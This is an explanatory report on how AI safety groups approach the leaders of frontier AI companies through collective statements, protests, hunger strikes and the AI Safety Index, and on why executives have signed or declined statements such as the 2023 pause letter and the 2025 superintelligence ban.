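# How safety advocates approach AI company leaders, why companies decline to sign collective statements, and what signatures change

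## Which collective statements on AI safety have company leaders been asked to sign?

Since 2023, non-profit groups concerned about the dangers of AI have written short public statements and invited scientists, public figures and the heads of AI companies to sign them. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a single-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction. They did not sign the call for a six-month pause published two months earlier, or the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. During 2026, some of them began to propose limits of their own. In late November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted the laboratories to agree on how capable superintelligence may become, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much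 smarter than people AI can get*.

### The companies and the groups

The companies that train the most capable general AI models are called frontier developers, and five of them matter most here. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Demis Hassabis is chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023 and merged it into his rocket company SpaceX in 2026.

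Two groups wrote the three statements that this section describes in full. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, wrote the pause letter and the call for a ban. Its public face is Max Tegmark, an MIT professor. He was its president in October 2025, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) called him its chair the following July. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and advocacy non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, published the one-sentence statement.

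Three campaign groups pressure the companies in other ways. PauseAI organises volunteers and protests for an international halt to training the most powerful systems. ControlAI mainly lobbies legislators for binding limits on superintelligence. Stop the AI Race protests to get chief executives to make a conditional pause pledge, a public promise to stop developing more capable models if every other major developer credibly does the same.

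### Four kinds of text

Company leaders commit to more by signing some kinds of statement than others. Those who sign a warning declare that a risk matters but take on no duty. Those who sign a request to governments go a little further, because they name a policy and who should enact it, though the work then falls to the state. The employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research.

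Some statements are promises about conduct that the signers themselves must keep. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which regularly grades nine AI companies, tracks several of these, including the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The last kind of statement calls for a type of AI development to be illegal until stated conditions are met. A company leader who is working towards that type of AI and signs such a statement is calling for a law against the company's own plans.

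Some statements fit more than one description. The institute's index lists endorsement of the 2025 superintelligence statement as a "voluntary commitment", alongside the Seoul commitments, although its signers promise nothing about their own actions. A professor who signed the 2023 pause letter was making a request of other people, while a chief executive who signed it would, in effect, have been promising that his company would stop.

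### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The signers called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

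The signers wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for the design of advanced AI, with outside auditors checking that developers followed them. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and the signers answered, "That point is now."

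The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", which a company would have needed to know. The institute later suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. The letter did ask all key actors to pause, not only OpenAI, which addressed one of the most common complaints about pauses, that a careful company would stop while its rivals carried on.

The letter had more than 1,100 signers when Kahn (2023) reported on it on 29 March, and the Future of Life Institute's page now shows 31,810. The early count may be unreliable because, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the text leaked onto social media before its release and someone maliciously added false names. The organisers then tightened their checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

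Musk, who was quietly setting up his own AI company at the time, was the best-known company leader to sign. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI, also signed. Altman did not sign because, he said, the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). Hassabis, Amodei and Zuckerberg did not sign either.

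### The one-sentence warning of May 2023

Many people who had not signed the pause letter signed a 22-word statement released on 30 May 2023. They declared that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, proposed the single-sentence format.

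The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. Hendrycks told Fortune that in a longer statement the core message can get lost and that "people might object to small details". The organisers explain on the statement's web page that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone who holds a view also knows that the others hold it, so nobody has to fear being the only one to speak up.

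More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI by the day of its release, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, and they brought much of their senior staff along:

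- **OpenAI:** Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist; Mira Murati, then chief technology officer; and the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.
- **Anthropic:** its president Daniela Amodei and the co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.
- **Google DeepMind:** its co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim.
- **Microsoft:** its chief technology officer Kevin Scott and its chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.
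- **xAI:** the co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, though not Musk.

The list gives each person's job at the time of signing, which can mislead a reader in 2026. Mustafa Suleyman is listed as head of Inflection AI, a start-up he has since left. Schulman is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence.

In their press release on the day, the organisers noted that no leader from Meta had signed. Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, did not sign either. The published list does include at least two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science.

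Altman signed the May statement but not the March letter. Meyer thought the statement's lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw", since it let company leaders stress how powerful their technology is without limiting their future options. That is a journalist's inference, but it fits the order of events. The two texts appeared about two months apart and expressed similar alarm. The largest difference between them is the March letter's demand for a pause, but they also had different organisers and lengths, and the letter said a good deal about propaganda, lost jobs and regulation that a reader could object to. Executives were therefore willing to sign a warning about the danger, but the comparison cannot show that the demand for a pause alone kept them from signing in March.

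### The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute published another statement, about thirty words long, on 22 October 2025. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which nobody should lift without "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such systems safely and keep them under control.

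The number of signatures grew quickly. The blogger Zvi, who signed the statement, reported 32,214 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. By December there were more than 120,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and the institute's website has since shown 134,015. The signatories are politically much more varied than those of earlier statements. They include the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

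The leaders of the large American developers did not sign the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. In *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, O'Brien (2025) reported that Tegmark had written to the chief executives of all major US developers but did not expect them to sign. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, none of them in the corporate leadership. It found no signatories at Meta, xAI or the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

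Zhang Peng of the Chinese developer Z.ai was the only AI company chief executive to sign. His signature shows that someone running an AI company can sign such a text, though the others' absence may still be explained by their companies' positions in the race.

Both conditions must hold before anyone lifts the prohibition. The text doesn't specify who decides whether they do, how broad the scientific consensus must be, or which scientists it must include. Consensus is a weaker test than proof, since scientists can agree that a risk is acceptably small without being able to rule it out.

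Public buy-in is vaguer still, because it could mean a referendum, an act of parliament or a run of good polls. If polls are the measure, the public has not bought in. In a US poll that the institute released alongside the statement, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing state of unregulated development, according to the institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). In a later survey of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026, 69% supported a prohibition until superintelligence is "proven safe". However, campaigners published both polls, and respondents were judging a technology that does not exist yet.

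Hardin's press release also defines the superintelligence to be prohibited more broadly than the statement does. The statement's preamble covers systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas the release has "most cognitive tasks" and omits "significantly". A developer could therefore reach the release's threshold well before the statement's.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed all three statements, wrote that the one calling for a "prohibition" is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He thought the signers were only asking for proper safeguards on a technology whose own developers see a serious risk that it will wipe out humanity. He is wrong on the plain wording, since a prohibition is a ban, but he has a better case about where the burden of proof lies. Regulators keep a new drug off the market until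 its maker has shown that it is safe enough, and this is not usually called a ban on drugs.

The comparison covers the statement's condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public buy-in, which is not a safety measure. Under the statement, a system that every expert considered safe would still be illegal if the public did not want it.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the Trump White House on AI, criticized the conditions from the other side. In the exchange Zvi collected, Ball said he would have kept silent if the signers had written that nobody should ever do this. He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. He also feared the global authority he thought enforcement would need.

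Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he thought the drafters had meant the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. Tegmark replied that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a rule on child labour is far easier to put into practice.

Tegmark's answer seems good enough for a public figure, who can state a goal and leave the drafting to legislators. A chief executive is in a harder position because he cannot tell from thirty words which of his company's projects would have to stop. Zvi reads the statement as covering only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, not ordinary AI products. On that reading, a company that thinks superintelligence is decades away gives up almost nothing by signing. But most of the companies named in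 the press coverage say they intend to build it soon.

### Who signed what

The table compares five chief executives across the three statements and the employees' letter of July 2026. The October 2025 statement is the only one of these texts for which an organiser has said publicly that he wrote to the chief executives himself, so a name missing from another text does not prove that the person was invited and declined. "No public answer found" means that neither the executive nor his company is known to have commented on that text.

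The July 2026 statement is a separate case because its organisers sought employees' signatures, though Amodei signed it anyway. Altman did not, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, but he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow down. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) includes the companies' replies.

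| Statement | Altman (OpenAI) | Amodei (Anthropic) | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Zuckerberg (Meta) | Musk (xAI) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Did not sign; criticised the text | Did not sign; no public answer found | Did not sign; no public answer found | Did not sign; no public answer found | Signed, before xAI's launch | Kahn; Meyer |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign; no public answer found | Did not sign; no public answer found | Center for AI Safety; Meyer |
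| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Did not sign; no public answer found | Did not sign; no public answer found | Did not sign; no public answer found | Did not sign; no public answer found | Did not sign; no public answer found | Future of Life Institute |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Did not sign; OpenAI agreed with the aim | Signed | No signature reported; Google had not replied to CNN | No signature reported; Meta declined to comment | No signature reported; no public answer found | The Standard; Gold |

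## How do advocacy groups approach the chief executives?

Advocacy groups write to chief executives privately, protest outside their offices, grade their companies, and try to reach them through staff, investors and legislators. Some groups combine several of these methods. The Future of Life Institute, for example, writes to executives, publishes statements for them to sign, and then includes the signatures in the evidence reviewers use to grade their companies.

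### Private letters and personal contact

Tegmark has said little about the letters he sent US chief executives about the October 2025 statement. He had not expected the executives to sign. He told O'Brien he felt for them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they could not resist the pressure to keep going. He concluded that campaigners should stigmatise the race until the US government "just steps in".

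By that account, the letters were mostly a courtesy. Tegmark would have welcomed an executive's signature, but he was counting on public opinion, and then on the government, to change what the companies do.

He had taken a similar view two years earlier. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* (2023), he thought the pause letter was a success because it had brought the dangers of AI into the mainstream, even though it had not produced a pause. In the Guardian interview that the article draws on, he also said that many corporate leaders had privately wanted to pause but felt trapped by competition.

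If he was right, some executives stayed off the letter because of their rivals and not because they disagreed with it. But Tegmark named nobody, so nobody can check. An executive who talks privately to a leading advocate of a pause also has every reason to sound sympathetic, since it costs him nothing. (Whether competition really does trap them is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

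The Center for AI Safety had more success with personal contact. The list for its 2023 warning was short enough for the organisers to check every name themselves. There is no record of who asked Altman, Hassabis and Amodei to sign, or of what they discussed beforehand.

The Center for AI Safety's press release took a friendly tone toward the companies. Hendrycks said "we need to be having the conversations that nuclear scientists were having" before the atomic bomb, and he asked industry and governments to confront the risk. The organisers put the three chief executives at the top of their list of notable signatories, ahead of the Turing Award winners, so an executive who signed appeared as a responsible leader alongside eminent scientists. The organisers also noted in the list that Meta's leaders had not signed, which is a mild form of pressure.

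### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, and he was still fasting two weeks later, when The SF Standard (2025) reported on him. He wrote that "we are in an emergency" and called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and repair the harm they had already done.

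Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike a few days later outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He asked for much less than Reichstadter. His "only ask", as quoted in Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), was for Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other frontier laboratories also stopped. Trazzi thought that if enough leaders said this publicly, it would lead to "global coordination around a pause".

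To meet Reichstadter's demand, Anthropic would have had to close down most of its work, whatever its competitors did. Trazzi's demand was easier to meet, because Hassabis could have done so with one sentence in an interview and DeepMind would have carried on until its rivals agreed. Neither company immediately answered Business Insider's request for comment, but that doesn't show what people inside the companies thought. Trazzi says that some DeepMind employees supported him internally.

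Hassabis did come close to the sentence Trazzi wanted. In January 2026 a Bloomberg journalist asked him whether he would support a collective pause, and he answered, "I think so." Stop the AI Race, the group Trazzi went on to lead, has put the exchange on its website. Hassabis did not present his answer as a promise by his company or as a reply to the protesters.

### The marches of 2026

Stop the AI Race has one demand, that the chief executive of each large AI laboratory publicly promise to pause work on new frontier models if "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

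The new wording is stricter than what Trazzi had asked of Hassabis, because it would also stop a company from training stronger models and using them internally without releasing them. The group would let people keep using existing systems during the pause and would have researchers move to narrower applications and safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. But the demand does not define a "major lab" or specify who would judge whether a rival had "credibly" stopped.

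Trazzi sees the pledge as a first step and leaves enforcement, which is harder, for later. He told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that he thinks "we can enforce" the conditional pause once everyone agrees on it.

Sloan, a writer who joined the July march, said he would have stayed at home if the theme had been that AI is bad. He came because the protesters had "an actual objective" that somebody could conceivably meet. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) lists rents, lost jobs and environmental harm among other marchers' complaints. Some of them also wanted companies to restrict all training of new models, so an executive might not have known which demand to answer.

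Financial Express reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had directly responded to the group by the July march. The closest thing to a reply is a passage Sloan found in a post by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. Its staff wrote that if there were systems for checking that developers had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

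Sloan thought this matched the spirit of the protesters' demand, with some extra clauses. The organisers were less satisfied because Anthropic had said it expected to pause but had not committed to pausing. They have a point, since Anthropic could revise an expectation without breaking its word. The post also made the pause depend on verification systems that do not yet exist. But the protesters' word "credibly" presumably requires some verification too, so the two sides are closer on this than the organisers' complaint suggests.

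In September the group turned to city officials and the companies' employees. Trazzi said that industry leaders had asked the US government to regulate AI and that it had rebuffed them. The protesters therefore marched on to City Hall and urged Mayor Daniel Lurie and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). They also called on OpenAI's and Anthropic's employees to quit. Altman and Amodei were both speakers that week at Dreamforce, a large technology conference next to Anthropic's office.

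A month later Max Blair, one of the group's organisers, spoke at a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. The rally was part of a walkout in 50 US cities and college campuses by people who wanted Congress to act (KQED, *‘Freeze AI Now’*, 2026). A non-profit called Irreplaceable organised the walkout. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions had launched it in August.

Reports of crowd size differ. For July, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gives no exact number, and Sloan estimated the "low hundreds". *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) gives the lowest figure for September.

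| Date in 2026 | Stops in San Francisco | Whom the protesters addressed | Size of the crowd there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Chief executives | Dozens (Campbell); nearly 200 (Trazzi) |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Chief executives | Over 200 (Hindustan Times); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | City authorities and company staff | About two dozen (Torrez); dozens (Africanews) |
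| 20 October | OpenAI | Congress | About two dozen (KQED) |

The autumn protests were much smaller, but this does not show that support had collapsed. The March and July marches were on Saturdays, whereas the September march was on a Thursday morning and the organisers had arranged it within days.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-documented contact between campaigners and companies is a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute sends to the companies it grades in its twice-yearly AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, the institute emailed a 35-question survey on 20 April. The questions covered whistleblower protection, outside testing before release, the companies' internal use of their own models, and safety teams.

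The staff combined the answers with public documents available by 3 June and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the domains to get an overall grade, according to its description of the method.

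| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No |

The five companies that answered took the top five places. Answering probably helps a little, because it gives the reviewers more evidence and one of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered. But a company with good practices to report also has more reason to fill in the form.

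*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Meta was the only American company that did not respond to the survey for the December 2025 edition. By the July edition, Meta had responded and risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had stopped responding and fallen from fourth to seventh. The survey alone does not explain these changes, because Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

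Tegmark told Kulp that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, citing Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress, though he was judging his own project. Still, the questionnaire does reveal facts that a petition could not. For example, OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

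Mistral, a French developer, did not respond, although Tegmark said in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that the institute "reached out many, many times". The company told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing AI. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, while the companies at the top of the ranking mostly don't. This might explain a low mark for some safeguards, but it is a poor reason for having no published safety framework.

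The index also lists requests for each company. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its earlier commitments to pause, and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It wants Google DeepMind to make clear who inside the company can halt a release. A chief executive can tell what he would have to do to satisfy these requests, but not what the thirty-word statement on superintelligence would require of him.

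The grades call for caution for two reasons. The institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and says it has to assume they are truthful. It also campaigns on the issues it grades, and two of the indicators measure cooperation with the institute itself, one through participation in its survey and the other through endorsement of its superintelligence statement.

Some of the reviewers are also campaigners. Russell signed all three statements described earlier, and Krueger proposed the format of the 2023 warning. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that clashed with OpenAI in 2025. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the campaigners grade more harshly than the others. It does publish the companies' answers and the evidence behind the grades.

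The Midas Project, a small watchdog group led by Tyler Johnston, works without the companies' cooperation. It tracks changes to AI companies' published safety policies, including unannounced ones, and checks whether the companies have kept their promises. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework. The framework xAI later published is dated 20 August 2025. xAI may have been planning to publish it anyway, but the Midas Project had found a dated promise that anyone could check.

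### Staff, shareholders and legislators

Chief executives need their employees, who can reach them more easily than any campaigner can. Campaigners have asked employees for very different things. The September marchers wanted them to resign, while the organisers of the July 2026 letter asked them only to sign a request to the US government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the criticism that followed the letter. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that some of the signers ran the companies concerned, and wrote that they "could just stop."

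*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes something between signing a statement and resigning. Researchers at the frontier companies would promise to take a step together that required some sacrifice, such as coming to work but refusing to do anything except safety projects. They would sign up on a website with their real names and proof of where they worked. The website's operators would keep the names secret until the pledge's trigger condition was met. Until then, they would publish only the number of pledgers at each company, with the companies' names disguised.

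This applies the logic of Stop the AI Race's demand to employees, since nobody has to act alone and a worried researcher doesn't have to be the first to speak up. The obvious weakness is the secret list. Its keepers would know which employees were ready to defy their managers, and a company's lawyers might try to obtain it.

Shareholders can do less to help campaigners. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a majority at its parent company, Alphabet, so outside investors can't pass a resolution that the founders oppose. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital used shareholder resolutions to ask both companies to report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI. This was a far milder request than a pause, but both resolutions failed.

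Legislators can compel a company to act whether or not its chief executive agrees. PauseAI says its chapters are meeting elected officials to demand binding limits on frontier AI and building coalitions with unions, student groups and parents' associations. The chapters also collect stories from people whose lives AI has already changed. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher at the July march, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations might not be enough by themselves but could move people to contact their representatives.

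### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's lawyers took an interest in these contacts. In 2025 Musk was suing to block the company's conversion into a more conventional for-profit business. As part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to non-profits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven recipients in October 2025.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. By his account, OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode supported, including messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees. Johnston said the company asked the Midas Project which journalists, congressional offices and former employees it had discussed the restructuring with.

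Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. He said Encode had involved itself in the case by filing a brief supporting Musk's position, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk.

This is a reasonable defence of a question about Musk's money, but a weak one of a request for messages about a state safety law, which had no obvious connection with OpenAI's corporate structure. It is also weaker for the Midas Project, which was not a party to the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly disagreed with the company, writing that "this doesn't seem great".

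A small group has to pay for a lawyer even if it hands over nothing, whatever OpenAI intended. A company employee thinking of talking to such a group also has to consider that the employer may later ask for their messages.

### Access and pressure

Advocates who rely on access to executives and those who rely on public pressure often agree about why the companies do not stop. Tegmark says the executives are stuck, and Trazzi told the July marchers that "they can't stop the race, unless other people stop". The two differ more in manner: Tegmark says "I really empathize for them", while Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei. Reichstadter and Sinofsky disagree with both men because they think the companies are responsible for stopping on their own.

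Campaigners who rely on private conversations with executives have to keep them confidential, so they cannot prove that the talks achieved anything. Those who protest outside the office can show a crowd and a clear demand, but they give the executive little reason to invite them in. The Future of Life Institute has combined some of both approaches. It gave Meta a D in December 2025, and Meta answered its questionnaire a few months later.

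Almost nothing about the groups' private contact with executives is public. Tegmark made one remark about his letters for the October 2025 statement, but their text, their dates and any replies are not public. For the 2023 warning, the only public detail is a line about how the organisers checked signatures. Successful approaches produce a public signature and failed ones usually leave no record, so nobody outside these groups can work out how often a private approach succeeds.

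## What reasons have companies given for not signing?

Most of the companies have given no reason. When the Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI "didn't immediately respond" to the Associated Press, according to O'Brien's *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'*. None of the four is known to have answered since. O'Brien doesn't name Anthropic or Microsoft there, so it is unclear whether he asked them.

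A company that doesn't answer a reporter within a day may just be slow. If it stays silent for a year, that looks more like a choice, but the reason is still unknown. An executive might think the ban is wrong, might agree with it but see no point in signing, or might have lawyers who advise against signing anything.

The institute's page for the statement instead includes older comments from five people who did not sign, as Gizmodo noted: Altman, Amodei, Musk, Mustafa Suleyman (who now runs Microsoft's AI division) and David Sacks (then the White House's AI adviser). Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But a person can believe that and still think the safest course is to build it himself, so the comment does not show what Altman thought of the ban.

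Musk's absence is especially hard to explain. HeQsigned the 2023 pause letter to put his support for a pause on record, and told a technology conference in France that June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023). He could have done the same in October 2025, when companies were no more likely to comply. xAI was competing at the frontier by then, which may have changed his mind, but he has not said so.

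The table lists the closest thing to a reason on record from each company. Altman's criticism of the pause letter is the only known case of one of these leaders explaining his objections to a text he had declined to sign.

| Company | Speaker and view | Date | What he was responding to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman: the pause letter lacked technical detail | April 2023 | The pause letter |
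| OpenAI | Altman: a slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion | July 2026 | No particular text |
| Anthropic | No reason found | | |
| Google | Sundar Pichai: missing out could be the biggest risk | 2025 | No particular text |
| Meta | Yann LeCun: fears of extinction are baseless | By mid-2025 | No particular text |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: the industry does not need to coordinate | September 2026 | Amodei's proposal to slow down together |
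| xAI | No reason found | | |
| Microsoft | Suleyman: superintelligence must stay under human control | November 2025 | No particular text |

### The text is badly drafted

Altman was asked about the pause letter on 13 April 2023, while speaking by video link to an audience at MIT. He said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* reports that he also agreed with parts of the letter's general argument.

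He gave two examples, reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. An earlier version of the letter claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," Altman said, calling the letter "sort of silly" on that point. He also said that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" with safety issues that the letter had "totally left out".

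The first example is weak because Altman himself said the mistake was in an earlier version. If OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 and did not plan to for some time, a six-month pause on training anything stronger would also have restricted it less than one might suppose.

Altman's second example is better. Under the letter's proposed pause, laboratories would have stopped training stronger models, but OpenAI could have kept connecting GPT-4 to new tools. In late March the company had released a plug-in that let the model browse the internet, which creates risks without any new training. However, this is an argument for a broader letter, which Altman did not propose. He said only that the letter was not "the optimal way to address" the problem.

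Six weeks later Altman signed the one-sentence warning, which, as Meyer pointed out, "hardly includes more nuance". The comparison is a little unfair to Altman, because a company has to know what to stop before it agrees to a pause, and the warning didn't commit anyone to stopping anything. Still, OpenAI has accepted vague language elsewhere. In March 2024 it joined Salesforce and other technology companies in signing a general letter about building AI responsibly (Davalos, 2024, *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly*).

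A redrafted letter could have met Altman's objection by limiting the computing power used in training. OpenAI had such a limit in its contract with Microsoft. Until late 2025, the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches human performance at all tasks, and capped how large a model Microsoft could train. Fortune (2025) reported that the cap was expressed as a number of calculations, and Suleyman called it "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size.

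The cap shows that OpenAI and Microsoft could agree on where to limit training when both had a reason to. A private contract is easier to write than a public pause, though, because it has two parties and either can go to court. As far as we know, nobody offered Altman a pause letter with a numerical limit, so we can't tell whether he would have signed one.

### Rivals would continue, or the benefits would come late

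The two best-known arguments against a pause are that rivals, especially in China, would keep developing AI, and that a pause would delay the benefits of better AI for patients and the economy. Both are hard to find in the companies' responses to any particular statement.

The first reason is best documented in OpenAI's own safety framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". This clause shows that OpenAI considers its rivals when planning safeguards, though it concerns safety requirements, not signatures. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

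Amodei is also worried about China. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that on 27 July 2026 he called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), because both were helping Chinese developers. The next day he signed the employees' letter, which acknowledges that no company or country will slow down unilaterally. The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by The Next Web, asked, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

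Amodei's signature suggests that an executive can take Catalini's question seriously and still sign, provided that the text asks for an international effort. The worry about rivals is a reason not to stop alone. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a text that asks everyone to stop, as the pause letter did. It has more force against the 2025 statement, which does not specify whether the ban would cover every country or only the signers' own. A clause delaying the ban until other countries adopted it would remove most of the difficulty on paper. (Whether anyone could rely on such a clause is a question about competition and verification, which the next section takes up.)

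Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made the argument about benefits most clearly at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, when he said, "The biggest risk could be missing out" (quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*, 2025). He was speaking months before the superintelligence statement existed, so he was expressing a general view rather than giving a reason for not signing it.

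The 2025 statement's preamble grants that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, and the ban would leave ordinary tools alone. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed, said he wanted "specific AI tools that can help cure diseases", as O'Brien reported. A company that refused to sign because of AI's benefits would therefore have to believe that the most valuable ones require superintelligence. That may be true, but it is a claim about future science that no company leader is known to have defended when declining to sign.

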